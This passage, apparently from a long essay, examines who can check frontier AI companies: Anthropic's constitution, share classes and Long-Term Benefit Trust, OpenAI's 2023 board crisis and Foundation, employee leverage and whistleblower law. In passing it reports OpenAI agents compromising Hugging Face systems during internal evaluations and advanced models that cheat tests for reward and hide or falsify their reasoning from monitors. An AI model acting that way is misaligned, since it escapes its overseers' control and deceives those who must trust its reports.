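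- Divided power: Anthropic writes the constitution, interprets it, enforces it and can rewrite it.
- Self-enforcing limits: nobody outside the company can make it pay for breaking its word.
- Permanence: a new owner or chief executive could discard the document.

Hall makes the same complaint about the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, though he thinks OpenAI was wise not to call it a constitution. The worry is familiar inside OpenAI too. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) launched a blog for one of the company's teams with James Madison's question about whether "parchment barriers" are enough to restrain power. *Positive Alignment* (2026) is more hopeful and describes published specifications as living social contracts. But a contract normally binds both sides, and a company can change its specification without the other side's agreement.

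Carlsmith, one of the constitution's two lead authors, defends publication on more modest grounds. In a Yale talk published as *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) argued that a public document lets people tell a bug from an intended behaviour, object to the intention and choose between AIs accordingly. This is a benefit, because outsiders need information to check a company. But publication gives them no means of making the company change, and Carlsmith grants that the word "constitution" can mislead.

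The information is also incomplete. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* page still limited the document to "mainline, general-access" models. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, law professor Abiri (2026) objects that this leaves out models for the US military, where the ethical stakes are among the highest. When the Department of Defense demanded Claude for all lawful purposes in February 2026, Anthropic based its refusal on limits in its contract, not on the constitution. Abiri also worries that such a thorough document can make questions look settled before the public has debated them.

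There is a good argument against making the constitution permanent now. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls it at best a second draft of an answer to extremely hard questions, and thinks Anthropic will need to change it as circumstances change. Even so, Anthropic could remain free to correct mistakes quickly while needing an outsider's consent to weaken the limits on itself.

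### An outside board with 90 days

Hall proposes an outside board for Anthropic with a single task, preventing dictatorship by a company, a government or an AI. Its contract would let it see internal deliberations, safety evaluations and deployment decisions. A vote of its members or a petition from employees could trigger a 90-day delay to leave time for an independent review. If Anthropic wouldn't accept that much, Hall would at least let the board warn the public.

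The promised access would meet the first condition for a binding check, which is information. The lever, a ninety-day delay, is harder to judge. It would hurt in an industry whose leaders are often only a few months apart, but the company could go ahead afterwards, and Hall doesn't specify what should happen if the review goes badly. Britain's House of Lords can similarly delay most bills by about a year but cannot normally stop them, so its objections matter only if they change the minds of voters or the elected House of Commons. A board at Anthropic would likewise need a regulator, a court or a worried workforce to act during the delay.

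Power over deployment would also not cover some dangers. The OpenAI agents that compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were running in internal training and security evaluations, so there was no release to delay. To cover such cases, the board would need authority over how a company uses its models internally.

The enforcer's motive and independence depend on details that Hall leaves open, including who would appoint its members and who would pay them. But he insists that the company must not be able to dismiss the enforcer or rewrite the contract on its own. He also suggests an insurer with audit rights could act as the enforcer. This may be better than a board of eminent people, because an insurer that missed a danger would have to pay for the damage.

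Many people at AI companies would object that a developer that binds itself will lose to one that doesn't. Hall replies that credible oversight might attract researchers who fear concentrated power, and that the first company to accept it could embarrass the others into following. Hall also suggests that a company could promise to accept outside review once OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. This conditional promise is probably the most practical option because the company gives up nothing until its rivals agree, but that also lets each company keep waiting for the others.

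Hall concedes that no outside body yet has the technical competence to evaluate frontier models. This matters less if the board can rely on specialists, as a judge relies on expert witnesses. In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and these evaluators could supply some of the expertise. But the board would lose some of its independence if the company picked the specialists, and 90 days may be too short to study a system that its own makers only partly understand.

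### How much power public input has given the public

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* distinguishes four meanings of democratising AI: wider use, public input into development, shared benefits and shared governance. Companies have offered a good deal of the first three, but only shared governance lets outsiders overrule a company.

The best-known experiment is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran in 2023. They invited a sample of about 1,000 Americans, representative by age, gender, income and geography, to contribute principles for an AI model. Researchers trained one model on the resulting public constitution and compared it with another trained on Anthropic's own principles.

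Abiri reports that the two sets of principles overlapped by about half. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on that version showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats the result as a step towards more democratic alignment.

The experiment shows that public drafting is feasible and need not make a model worse. But its participants had power only over an experimental model and could not require Anthropic to use their principles in its products. Abiri complains that the 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment or apply its lessons. The lower bias of the public's model is welcome but has little to do with legitimacy, since people would have had just as strong a claim to a say if the model had scored worse. The sample was also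 entirely American, while people use Claude in dozens of countries.

Later consultations reached different people but gave them no more authority. Sixteen outsiders, including a priest and a bishop, gave detailed comments on the 2026 constitution, but Anthropic was free to ignore them. The company also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). That survey left out everyone who is affected by Claude without using it.

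OpenAI has put more emphasis on access. Shubham (2026) reported in *“AI should not concentrate power in a few hands,” says Sam Altman* that in April 2026 Altman promised to resist AI's potential to concentrate power "in the hands of the few", and the company acknowledged that wider access alone would not be enough. On 8 June Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that they did not want power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". They published this alongside news that OpenAI had filed for a stock-market listing, which Altman has since ruled out for 2026.

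In the June statement, Altman and Pachocki call for public oversight and for an international organisation that could help coordinate a slowdown when needed. They don't offer anyone outside OpenAI a vote, a veto or a seat on its board. Their firmest commitments are about use and benefits. A personal AGI would give a person a very useful tool, but no added control over OpenAI.

Some proposals would give the public more control over a model's rules. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) builds on Abiri's idea of "public constitutional AI", in which a political community adopts the rules for a model, publishes its reasons and amends the rules through public procedures. Auditors could then compare the model's behaviour with the public text. *Living constitutions* (2026) recommends a participatory process for "sovereign" models, which serve a particular country, and claims that they have a democratic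 legitimacy that commercial AI lacks. That claim depends on the country, because a government that ignores its citizens would gain very little legitimacy by asking them to help draft a model's rules.

Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, want Anthropic to base its undefined ethical terms on human rights law. This would at least tie the company to texts it cannot amend, although someone would still have to enforce them.

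The Collective Intelligence Project also suggests a council of experts and members of the public, whose decisions "may or may not be binding". It also proposes a golden share, which an outside organisation would hold and could use to stop specified violations of the company's mission. Of all these ideas, the golden share comes closest to a veto. But its holder would have to learn of a violation in time, and the company's own employees are the most likely to see one early.

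## Can employees bind a frontier AI company?

A developer's employees usually see a new model well before outsiders do. They run the safety tests and read the results, including those the company never publishes. They are also hard to replace, because few people know how to train a frontier model and rival developers are eager to hire them. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation declines, people can leave it, which he called exit, or complain and organise to change it, which he called voice. AI researchers can do both more easily than most workers.

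In theory, this makes staff the strongest candidate for a binding check. But when almost all the staff of a frontier developer acted together in 2023, they overturned a check on their chief executive.

### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its directors had a duty to a charitable mission. The board's six members that autumn were Altman, Brockman, chief scientist Sutskever, and three independent directors. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

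In October 2025, Sutskever gave a sworn account of what happened next, for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The independent directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo in a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

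McCauley testified at the trial that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Toner testified that Altman's "resistance of board oversight" was among the reasons for firing him, CBS News reported.

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, telling the public little more than that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Brockman and several senior researchers resigned the same day. According to McCauley's testimony, the directors then heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

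OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that this would be consistent with the mission. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but practical obstacles soon ended the talks. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered Altman and Brockman a new AI research group and promised jobs to every OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

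By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They demanded that the remaining directors reinstate Altman and resign. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the letter as saying that they "may choose to resign", which did not commit them to resigning. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

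The board gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers. A law firm's review later found "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board, as Fortune (2024) reported, but concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

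The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and the staff had no legal right to stop them. In Acemoglu's terms, the board had *de jure* power, but the staff had *de facto* power because a company with 23 employees left could not have trained a model or kept ChatGPT running for long. Microsoft's offer mattered a great deal because it let employees threaten to quit without risking their careers.

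None of this proves that the board was right about Altman. Sutskever called its process "rushed" and blamed inexperience. He had relied on Murati's word for several accusations and had not thought to ask the other people involved. He also hadn't expected employees "to feel strongly either way". The staff had seen almost none of the evidence, so they were judging a sudden, unexplained dismissal. But any later director who considers dismissing Altman knows that OpenAI could lose its workforce as a result.

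Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, thought the new board was also less focused on safety. She testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team and its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control.

### Employees as "superstakeholders"

One explanation for the revolt is money. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, develops this explanation from the work of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They use "amoral drift" to mean that public companies tend to shed their social commitments over time, even when most of their shareholders care about those commitments.

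Suppose a company that doesn't pollute has a million shares, and a bidder offers $10 a share above the market price because it plans to save money by polluting a river. The shareholders would gain $10 million in total, and the people downstream would suffer $30 million of damage. A single owner who gave those people's losses half the weight of her own gains would count the damage as $15 million and refuse. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling, and her decision would almost certainly not change the outcome. She feels responsible for hardly any of the damage, so she sells, and so do the others. Boards expect such bids, so they pollute first to keep bidders away.

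OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to prevent this kind of drift by shielding their boards from shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they guarded against the wrong people. Young companies have little cash, so they pay scarce researchers and essential suppliers partly in equity, a share of future profits. These "superstakeholders" want a high valuation as much as any investor does, and they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their work or their computers. Ordinary salaried employees tend to prefer a cautious employer because they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails. AI researchers with equity get much of the gain from a risky strategy, and losing their jobs would hurt them less because they can quickly find new ones.

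The timing of the OpenAI revolt fits this account. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to buy shares from employees when the board fired Altman, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Some outside investors considered valuing their OpenAI stakes at zero. The sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Employees who signed the letter were therefore protecting a large sum of money, and perhaps their first real chance to collect it.

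But the staff had other reasons to sign. Many liked Altman, the board had barely explained itself, and Toner has since said that many feared retaliation if they didn't support him. The chapter acknowledges that it "can only speculate" about what happened. The revolt would have looked much the same whether the staff acted out of greed or loyalty.

Sutskever does not fit the theory well, because he owned equity and still wrote the memo that led to Altman's dismissal. He testified that he was not concerned about losing his stake that weekend, although his lawyer would not let him say how much it was worth. OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam told the same court that his equity was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Two months later, Achiam signed a public request for tools to slow AI down.

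In Hart and Zingales's model, people act on their conscience to the extent that they feel responsible for the outcome, so staff may behave differently from shareholders. A small shareholder can tell herself that her vote makes no difference, but an engineer who trains a dangerous model plays a much more direct part in the outcome. Equity probably pushes most staff towards profit most of the time, but not always strongly enough to outweigh their conscience.

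*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety targets and fewer if it has accidents. Somebody trustworthy would have to measure safety, and the chapter favors an outside evaluator over a board that might itself drift. Timing is also a problem, because such awards usually pay out after about three years and some dangers could take longer to appear.

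### When staff pressed for restraint

The best-known employee victory came at Google in 2018. The company had a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel it and to promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The signers were fewer than 5 per cent of Google's workforce and Maven was a small part of its business, so a minority can win when the company gives up little by conceding. But Google kept the power to revise its principles, and in February 2025 it dropped the weapons pledge.

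By then staff at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, were already organising. About 200 of them had signed a letter in May 2024 asking its leaders to end military contracts, and some told Time that they got no meaningful response. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of the dropped pledge and Google's dealings with the Israeli military. A union lets staff act together without resigning. But a union that wins recognition through Britain's statutory procedure gains the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, not over the staff's main complaint, which is who the customers are.

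An early obstacle at OpenAI was that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. One former employee, Jacob Hilton, said he signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity" (Fortune, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, refused to sign and was prepared to give up his shares. After journalists exposed the terms in May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and should never have had the provision. The company then released former staff from the agreements. Equity had kept people quiet because the company could threaten to confiscate it. The problem was employees' independence more than their motives, so a safety bonus paid in shares would not have fixed it.

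A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published the "right to warn" letter, six of them anonymously. They described the companies' staff as "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", as quoted in The Hill. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism about risks, to set up anonymous channels to boards and regulators, and to promise not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it welcomed rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline, but this did not meet the last demand, which would have reduced its control the most.

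Former employees can object more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date. In April 2025 twelve of them filed a court brief accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission, as Fortune (2025) reported. Less than two weeks later, some joined the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell in an open letter against OpenAI's plan to restructure. In May OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The former staff supplied arguments and publicity, but the attorneys general had the legal power over the plan.

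Staff had less success in early 2026, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to resist the same pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI still made its own agreement with the Pentagon, which the company said contained limits on both uses.

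Staff from several rival companies published another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face incident became public. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signers, lists 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

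This letter put little pressure on the companies, because their leaders agreed with it. Amodei signed it, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signers argued that no company can safely slow down alone, which is a good reason to address a government. Roughly 7 per cent of OpenAI's approximately 4,500 employees in 2026 signed, compared with 97 per cent who signed for Altman's return. Of the letter's 1,134 signers, 267 stayed anonymous, even though Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist agreed with them.

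### Doubts about unreleased models

Staff have since raised a more serious worry about their own employers. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of 24 November, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They say many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests.

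The sources gave two main technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, also teaches capable models to cheat for a higher score. Researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

Some staff think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

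An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. As evidence, the spokesperson noted that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

Anonymous sources can't show how common these doubts are, and a reporter who looks for worried employees will find them. But more than two dozen people is too many to dismiss as a few malcontents, and neither company denied the central claim in its reported response. Anthropic's point about internal models is also correct, as the Hugging Face incident showed. If companies stop releasing their best models, outsiders will know even less about them, and employees will be nearly the only people able to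 raise an alarm.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects some of these employees. Frontier developers may not punish them for reporting a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. The act also bars contracts that would prevent such reports, so OpenAI's old exit terms could not lawfully prevent a protected disclosure. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

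The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and brief their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

The act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it leaves out contractors. For example, it might not have covered an engineer who noticed the strange network traffic from OpenAI's agents in May 2026 if her job was to keep the network running. Even if it did, she would have had to connect the traffic with a possible catastrophe. Her case would have been easier if she knew the company had broken one of the act's own rules.

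Other laws fill part of the gap. California protects employees in general when they report illegal conduct to the authorities, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Federal law protects staff of listed companies who report fraud on shareholders, and this now applies to Anthropic, which has gone public. But it doesn't protect an employee whose company truthfully describes a dangerous model and goes ahead with it. The European Union's whistleblower directive is broader, since it covers contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press.

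SB 53 has no such protection for employees who talk to the press, so Mills's sources had good reason to stay anonymous. They could have gone to the attorney general instead, but a report to an official can stop a dangerous project only if the official has the power to stop it, and whistleblower protection doesn't create that power.

### Why leaving is a poor way to slow a company

OpenAI staff could threaten to leave in 2023 because Microsoft offered them the same work under the same boss. Employees who want slower development have no such option. If they move to a rival, they will probably help it build similar models. If they leave the industry, the company replaces them with people who worry less. Jan Leike, who helped lead the Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic, which was founded by employees who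 had left OpenAI earlier. OpenAI kept growing after both departures. Hirschman warned that when leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

Employees would put more pressure on the company by refusing to do dangerous work than by resigning, because the company would lose their labour while the objectors stayed. But the company can easily fire one person who refuses, so many people would have to refuse at once. OpenAI has no recognised union, and American law protects strikes mainly when they concern pay and working conditions. Employees will also have less leverage if AI takes over more of the research.

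Of the four conditions for a binding check, employees come closest to meeting the first, information, but their knowledge is scattered, as the slow discovery of OpenAI's runaway agents showed. Their motives are mixed. They do worst on independence, because the company can dismiss them, restrict what they see and decide how many shares to grant them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes a charter under which Anthropic's common stockholders, mostly founders and employees, could elect one director, who could not outvote the rest of the board.

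Staff would be more useful for warning a body that has the power to restrain the company than for trying to restrain it themselves. Under Hall's proposal in Free Systems, for example, an employee petition could delay a deployment by 90 days. Nobody would have to resign, and signatures could stay secret from management. The petition would need to go to a body that can withstand both the chief executive and a workforce that sides with the chief executive. OpenAI's board could not do this in 2023.

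## Do trusts, foundations and founders' shares bind those in charge?

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but they could not keep him out. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten the rules on who controls them. Anthropic's new rules took full effect on 20 November 2026, when its share offering closed. The day before, when the shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* who can say no when the company's commercial interests conflict with its mission.

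At an ordinary listed company, shareholders control those in charge by electing the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* notes that the company's directors may weigh the public good against profit. But shareholders could normally replace any director who gave up a lot of profit. Anthropic therefore added a mission guardian, a body with no financial stake that can overrule investors to protect the company's stated purpose.

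### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of common stock. In the table, "general vote" means the vote on matters that go to shareholders as a whole, including the election of three of the seven directors.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Claim on profits |
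|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | At most 49.9 per cent of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
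| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

Anthropic's single Class F share lets the founders keep control while giving away most of their equity. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent, and with ordinary shares they would give away the votes too. The F share keeps 50.1 per cent of the general vote however many new shares Anthropic issues, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, roughly a tenth of the company between them, so for now they have more than 50.1 per cent of the vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes the shares of two charities under agreements the charities can't revoke, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

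The founders control the F share's votes only if most of them agree on how to cast them. Otherwise, those votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders back it by 60 to 40. The F share's votes then also split 60 to 40 in favour, and the proposal passes. If the founders were seriously divided, the other shareholders would therefore decide. The F share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

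Amazon and Google own far more of Anthropic than the founders do, but their Class N shares carry no general vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) puts their stakes at 14.6 and 13.4 per cent just after the listing. Class N shares normally become Class A shares only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so the two companies can't convert their own stakes into votes. Any influence they have comes from their contracts with Anthropic. Anthropic also put Class N shares worth about 5 per cent of the company into a fund for public benefit, and these have no general vote either.

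Class E is the most unusual of the five classes and may be very important to the trust. It gives employees a vote on a few matters but no money, and an employee who joins a competitor loses it.

### Three decisions

The trust alone elects and removes the directors in its four seats, though Zinner notes that one of these seats carries an additional approval requirement. The founders can elect the other three directors even if every other shareholder votes against their candidates. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust and the founders can therefore together choose the entire board.

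The trust can choose a majority of the board, but it has that majority only when it fills its seats. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, found that one of the trust's four seats was still vacant in early October after a director resigned in May. For about five months, that left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Amodei, could have broken a tie between them unless he had a conflict of interest.

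Selling the company is harder, because the trust's four directors could block a sale on the board and the founders could block it in the shareholder vote. Delaware law normally requires a merger to be approved by the board and then by the holders of a majority of the votes. A hostile buyer who acquired every Class A share would still have only 49.9 per cent of the general vote and no say over the trust's seats. The structure probably works best here, because a chief executive who wanted to sell to a company with less interest in safety would need the agreement of people he doesn't appoint.

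However, the directors have to use their own judgement rather than follow the trust's instructions. The trust can only choose people it expects to judge well and remove them if they don't. It could lose a vote on a sale if one of the directors it chose thought the price was good.

Accounts differ most on what it takes to abolish Anthropic's trust, partly because the terms have changed. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a "failsafe" that let a supermajority of stockholders amend the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. By October 2026, loops could find no such override in the company's charter. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's agreement and large majorities of several classes of shareholder. loops inferred that any way of ending the trust must be in the trust agreement,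 which Anthropic had not published.

Anthropic published the trust agreement with its stock-market filing on 26 October. Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from a close reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This fits the design of Class E, which gives employees votes on a few matters and excludes the founders. But it is one reader's summary, and overruling a trust may not be the same as abolishing it. Anthropic amended the filing at least three times before the listing (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), so the final terms could differ.

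If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and employees could override the trust together, but neither group could do it without the other. The trustees, Amazon, Google and the public could not stop them. The power to override the trust, which investors held in 2023, would have passed to the company's leaders and staff. The same two groups defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, but they had to threaten to resign, while at Anthropic they might only have to vote.

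The company has also planned for a future without its founders. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, explains that once the F share is gone, the directors will divide into three groups serving three-year terms. This is an old defence against takeovers, since it stops a buyer from replacing the whole board in one election. It would matter most if the trust had also lost its share, because a buyer can't win a majority while the trust elects four of the seven directors. Without the trust, Anthropic's directors would still have to respect its public benefit purpose, but there would be no trustees to remove them if they neglected it.

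### What the trustees can do

Four of the trust's five positions were filled at the end of October. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security.

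When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it stressed that the trustees own no equity and are independent of the company's management and investors. This addresses the problem that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes, because trustees don't get richer when the share price rises. They are also hard for management to replace, because existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. Terms last one year and can be renewed without limit.

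The trustees must tell the board's nominating committee in advance about a new trustee. That committee includes Daniela Amodei, who is a founder of Anthropic, its president and the chief executive's sister. Nasdaq normally expects this kind of committee to consist of independent directors, but she can serve because it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic counts as one because of the trust's power over its board. The committee can't veto a new trustee, but advance notice gives management time to object.

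The trustees' motives are harder to judge. They lose no money whether they stop a profitable model or fail to stop a dangerous one. They do risk their reputations, which were strong for all four before they joined. That risk may be enough to make them act on clear evidence of danger, but it may also make them reluctant to start a public fight with the founders when the evidence is ambiguous, as evidence about AI risk often is.

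The trust is weakest at getting information and acting quickly. It has no authority over strategy or daily management, and influences the company by choosing directors and giving advice. Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify it in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The purpose, loops presumed, was to give the trust time to act through its directors. But trustees with demanding jobs elsewhere are unlikely to notice strange behaviour in an internal test unless somebody tells them.

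If an engineer does tell the trustees, they would have to persuade their four directors to halt the project, or find and elect new directors who would. The board would then have to order the halt, and the chief executive would have to carry it out. If he refused, the board could dismiss him, and the staff would have to decide whom to follow. Each step is possible, but together they could easily take longer than the two months or so that OpenAI needed to understand what its runaway agents were doing in 2026.

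Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of its four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, which supports his view. They could hire experts or rely on the company's outside evaluators, but management would find it harder to explain a problem away if at least one trustee could read a safety report without help.

The trust's power has the advantage of covering the whole company. A board majority can stop a training run or an internal deployment as well as a public release. Andy Hall's proposed outside board would act faster, but on a much narrower range of decisions.

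### OpenAI's Foundation

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the non-profit above it the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time. This gives it more formal power than Anthropic's trust, which chooses only four of seven directors.

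The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained several conditions before letting the plan go ahead. The most important concerns the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation, not the company. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can even halt the release of a model that the company's own safety thresholds would permit. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

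The committee's power to stop a release is more direct than any power Anthropic's trustees have, because it doesn't need to replace a director or win a vote on the company's board first. Its power over internal use is less clear, because halting a release is the strongest step named in the conditions. The committee could presumably order precautions for a system like the one that compromised Hugging Face. Whether it could order the company to switch the system off might depend on how its lawyers read the phrase "mitigation measures".

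The overlap between the two boards is a bigger problem. After Lawrence Summers resigned as a director in November 2025, the company had seven directors, including Altman, and all seven also sat on the Foundation's eight-member board. The only Foundation director not on the company's board was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee and can observe the company's board meetings. Any other Foundation director who served on his committee was therefore also a director of the company whose models it was reviewing.

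If the company's board approved a release and the Foundation then had to decide whether that was a mistake, most of the same people would make both decisions. As Foundation directors they would have different legal duties, and they could change their minds. But they would have the same information and loyalties, and would be embarrassed to reverse themselves. The conditions required the Foundation to have at least two directors, including Kolter, from outside the company's board within a year. Two such directors could object, but they couldn't outvote the rest.

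The Foundation's financial stake in the company further complicates its position. The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, while Microsoft held about 27 per cent and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. It also received a warrant that will give it more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Its charitable work depends on this wealth, so a director could vote for a risky release in the sincere belief that its success would pay for a great deal of medical research.

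The stake also helps by giving the Foundation a reason to pay attention and making investors more comfortable with the Foundation's power, because the Foundation loses money whenever they do. But it makes the Foundation more like a large shareholder with unusual rights than a guardian of the mission.

### Founders' control at other companies

No trust or foundation oversees the founders of Google and Meta. Both companies give most of their founders' shares ten votes each, while ordinary investors get one vote per share or none. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 per cent at Meta, with well under a fifth of the shares. Most of Meta's outside shareholders have repeatedly voted to end this arrangement and have lost every time. At SpaceX, Elon Musk has a large majority of the votes.

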